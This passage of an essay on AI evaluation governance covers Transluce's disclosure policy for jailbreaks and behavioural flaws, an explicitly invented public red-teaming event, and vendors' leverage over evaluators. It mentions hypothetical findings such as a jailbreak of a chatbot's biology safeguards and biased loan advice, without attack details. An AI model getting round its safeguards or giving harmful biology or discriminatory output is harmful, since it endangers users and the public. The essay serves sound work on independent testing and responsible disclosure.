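Adan and colleagues object that organisations that already had the necessary resources did most of the drafting. In their own study of twelve African AI evaluation projects, teams that designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and access to the models never achieved more than partial independence. They also describe a 2025 international test of AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of the Kenyans running a model themselves. The Kenyans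 were credited as co-authors but may not have been able to repeat the test. A hacking event can put its participants in the same position if they write attacks on a platform they can't use after the conference closes.

### Transluce treats two kinds of flaw differently

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which took its current form in August 2026, shows how an evaluator can meet requirement 5.4. Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws and promises vendors advance notice mainly for security vulnerabilities.

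A flaw counts as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, an attacker could soon use it to do real harm, and the developer could feasibly make a specific fix. Ordinary software holes qualify, and so do a few of the worst weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the product is publicly available, Transluce then waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw. Transluce may also warn other companies whose models could have the same weakness. The NDA for OpenAI's biology bounty would appear to forbid such warnings.

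The other category covers most problems with a chatbot's behaviour, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in mental distress. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or leave people using a worse product without knowing.

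It makes sense to have different disclosure rules for security flaws and harmful chatbot errors, because secrecy affects users differently in each case. Publishing a security flaw before it is fixed can help attackers, so the vendor should hear about it first. But if a chatbot invents doses of children's medicine, a child can be harmed without any attack, and parents who learn of the problem can stop asking it for doses. A vendor that demands 90 days of silence for both kinds of flaw is applying a software security rule to a case where its main effect may be to protect sales.

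Some flaws don't fit neatly into either category. For example, a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix may fail the third condition even though it is dangerous. Transluce makes an exception for such cases and can withhold details that would do more harm than good, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. It can also withhold some of its attack prompts to check later whether a repair worked. Finally, it may give no advance notice to a company that retaliates against researchers or offers them no safe harbor, which gives vendors a reason to treat critics decently.

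The exception for binding agreements is the weakest part of the policy. If Transluce accepts a contract in exchange for special access, the contract may prevent it from following its normal rules, and Transluce promises only to keep to their spirit as far as the contract allows. A vendor could get around the 60-day limit by offering better access to the model in return for an NDA. Transluce also has working relationships with the companies it studies. *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, its appeal for donations, mentions that developers have used Transluce's systems to align models such as Claude 4. That experience probably improves its evaluations, but it also means Transluce has relationships with developers that it could lose.

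### An invented event

Organisers of a public event could combine these ideas. The event that follows is invented, as are its vendors and all its figures.

Three AI companies each pay $100,000 to a neutral holder, in this case a university foundation with no other ties to them. They pay before the event, and a company that withdraws gets no refund. The foundation spends $150,000 on prizes, $60,000 on judges and $50,000 on staff and computing, and keeps $40,000 in reserve for repeat tests and legal advice.

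Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar on a national scale. AI companies would have to pay into a fund, but neither they nor the evaluators would help run it. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests that no contributor could veto. Chowdhury and her co-authors work in AI evaluation, so they might benefit from a steady source of funds. Another plan for pooled money, published by Tech Policy Press, would have the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set up the fund. The Forum would not be a neutral holder of the money, because its members include the companies being tested.

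The invented event's judging panel has five independent members. Each vendor also has a non-voting seat, because vendors know things that outside judges don't. Its representative can see the evidence, explain how the product works and argue that a finding is wrong, but must leave the room before the five members vote. At the 2024 contest, the vendor's staff and their partners did the judging.

The vendors receive the findings on the day the event closes. The organisers publish the results 90 days later, with the companies' names. The panel can withhold for up to 30 more days any details that would help an attacker.

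Suppose participants report two problems with one company's chatbot. They found a way past its safeguards on dangerous biology, and they found that it gives worse loan advice to people with certain surnames. They tested 200 pairs of questions that differed only in the name, and the advice was worse in 46. On day 80, the company objects that it has not finished fixing the first problem and that the loan test is unrealistic. It wants both findings kept private for another six months and threatens to withdraw its money.

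The threat has no effect because the foundation already has the money. The panel meets on day 82. It accepts that the details of the biology attack are dangerous and delays their release until day 120. It refuses to delay the loan finding, since nobody could use it to attack anything, but agrees that the company's objection to the test may be valid. The foundation pays $8,000 from the reserve to repeat the test with more realistic questions, and this time the advice is worse in 38 of 200 pairs.

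On day 90 the organisers publish the company's name, both sets of figures for the loan test, and the company's objection in its own words. They also report that participants got past the biology safeguards and how serious the panel considers this, and they commit to publishing the details by day 120. The company has won a month's delay for the details that could hurt someone and a fairer description of the other findings.

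If the company cuts off access on day 81, so that nobody can repeat the test, the panel publishes the original result and explains why it couldn't check it. Otherwise a vendor could suppress a bad result by refusing to cooperate at the end. Kalkar and colleagues recommend much the same for evaluations generally. They say evaluators should be able to conclude that the evidence was insufficient, and the report should identify what the company withheld.

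The 30-day limit needs one exception. If the chatbot produced usable instructions for growing a pathogen, the panel should be able to remove them permanently, as long as it tells readers it has done so. The vendor should not be able to make that decision.

These arrangements barely cover what researchers attack, who the researchers are or what happens to them later, so the organisers need three more rules, which are in the table with the others.

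| Rule at the invented event | Decision it protects | What a vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers fix the targets and permitted methods before vendors pay | What researchers attack | Supply an older model |
| Organisers admit participants and issue the access keys | Who takes part | Decline to join |
| Vendors have a seat on the panel but no vote | Which findings count | Keep useful information from the judges |
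| Named results appear on day 90, with at most 30 days' delay for dangerous details | What gets published, and when | Ask a court to stop publication |
| Vendors promise not to sue participants or close their accounts over permitted work | What happens to researchers afterwards | Leave a critic out of its next private programme |
| Vendors pay in advance and can't reclaim the money | All five, since a vendor can't threaten to withhold it | Refuse to pay for next year's event |

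Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows the limit in the last entry of the table. Meta funded the board through a trust that it can't revoke, starting with $130 million for six years, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to add more. Similarly, a vendor that pays for an event in advance makes this year's judges independent, but they can't be sure it will fund next year's event.

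### Vendors can refuse

These rules may lead a company to stay away. If all three did, the organisers would lose the $300,000 and probably any safe way for a crowd to attack the hosted models. METR's experience suggests that evaluators depend heavily on developers' cooperation. It labels ten of the 13 evaluations it lists from March 2023 to November 2025 as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models people can download.

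Publishing names doesn't always deter companies. Gray Swan ranks models by name and still works with at least one AI developer. A company that expects to do well may also want its name in the results, which makes its rivals' absence mildly embarrassing. Organisers can make that absence visible by listing everyone they invited. Governments can make outside scrutiny compulsory. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits for catastrophic risks, whether or not they like the terms. But no such law requires anyone to attend a hacking event.

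A vendor might instead join and supply an older model, or one with extra filters that ordinary customers don't get. Organisers can insist on the version on sale the day the event opens, and check that they received it by sending the same questions through an ordinary account. Even an honest vendor may have replaced the model by day 90, and it will then dismiss the results as out of date. The organisers could use some of the reserve to repeat the most serious attacks on the new version. If these still work, the vendor's complaint is wrong, and if they don't, the public learns that the company fixed something.

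Contract negotiations may be the most expensive obstacle. At $500 an hour, the whole $40,000 reserve would buy 80 hours of legal work, and negotiating with three companies that have their own legal departments could use that up before anyone agreed on a contract. A standard, non-negotiable contract would keep legal fees down, but the event would lose any vendor whose lawyers insist on changes.

Security precautions add to the expense when vendors give unusually deep access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that background checks and escorts for visiting evaluators can make a review slower and more costly. A crowded conference hall is a poor place for such access, so companies will probably never offer their most closely guarded models at an event with open registration.

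### When weaker terms are worth accepting

If an organiser insists on every rule, vendors may refuse to provide anything to test. The medical device lab accepts manufacturers' own disclosure policies, and in return researchers can work on equipment that few of them could otherwise get. If they find a fault in an infusion pump and the manufacturer repairs it, patients benefit even if the researchers' blog post about it is delayed.

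AI companies offer a stronger version of this bargain. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that such evaluators should see as much as senior staff doing similar work. No public event could offer that much access, and a flaw found before release may never harm anyone. But the same proposal warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing had already begun.

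Weaker terms at one event also affect organisers who never agreed to them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the investments they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so every agency had a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same could happen among AI evaluators. If one hacking event offers vendors anonymity, they have less reason to attend another that publishes their names.

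Organisers should therefore be choosy about what they give up. Extending the wait from 90 days to 150 keeps the public waiting 60 days longer. That may be tolerable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less so for one that is already hurting users. A vendor can reasonably check a report for trade secrets if it has to mark the exact passages and somebody else rules on them. Anonymity is a bigger concession, as it was at DEF CON in 2023. A veto over publication can keep an entire finding from the public, and vendors would be most tempted to use it on the worst findings.

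Researchers also have to get something worthwhile in return for the concession. If they promise silence to test a model they could have reached through an ordinary account, they gain little beyond some legal protection. A longer delay may be reasonable in exchange for access to an unreleased model or a look at how a safeguard works internally.

An event that accepts weaker terms should publish them before registration opens, so that researchers can decide whether to take part, and update them when the results appear. Readers would need to know:

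- who paid, how much, and whether they could ask for it back
- which version of each model participants attacked, and how it differed from the one on sale
- what the vendors excluded, and their reasons
- who chose the participants and judges
- who read the results before publication, and what changes they asked for
- how many findings remain unpublished, and when they will come out.

METR already does part of this through its labels and by disclosing OpenAI's review of its GPT-5 report. Most of the list would fit on one page and reveal nothing useful to an attacker. A vendor may still want the terms kept secret, as happened with OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. Organisers should turn down a contract like that even if the access is very good, because readers could not know to treat the results with caution.
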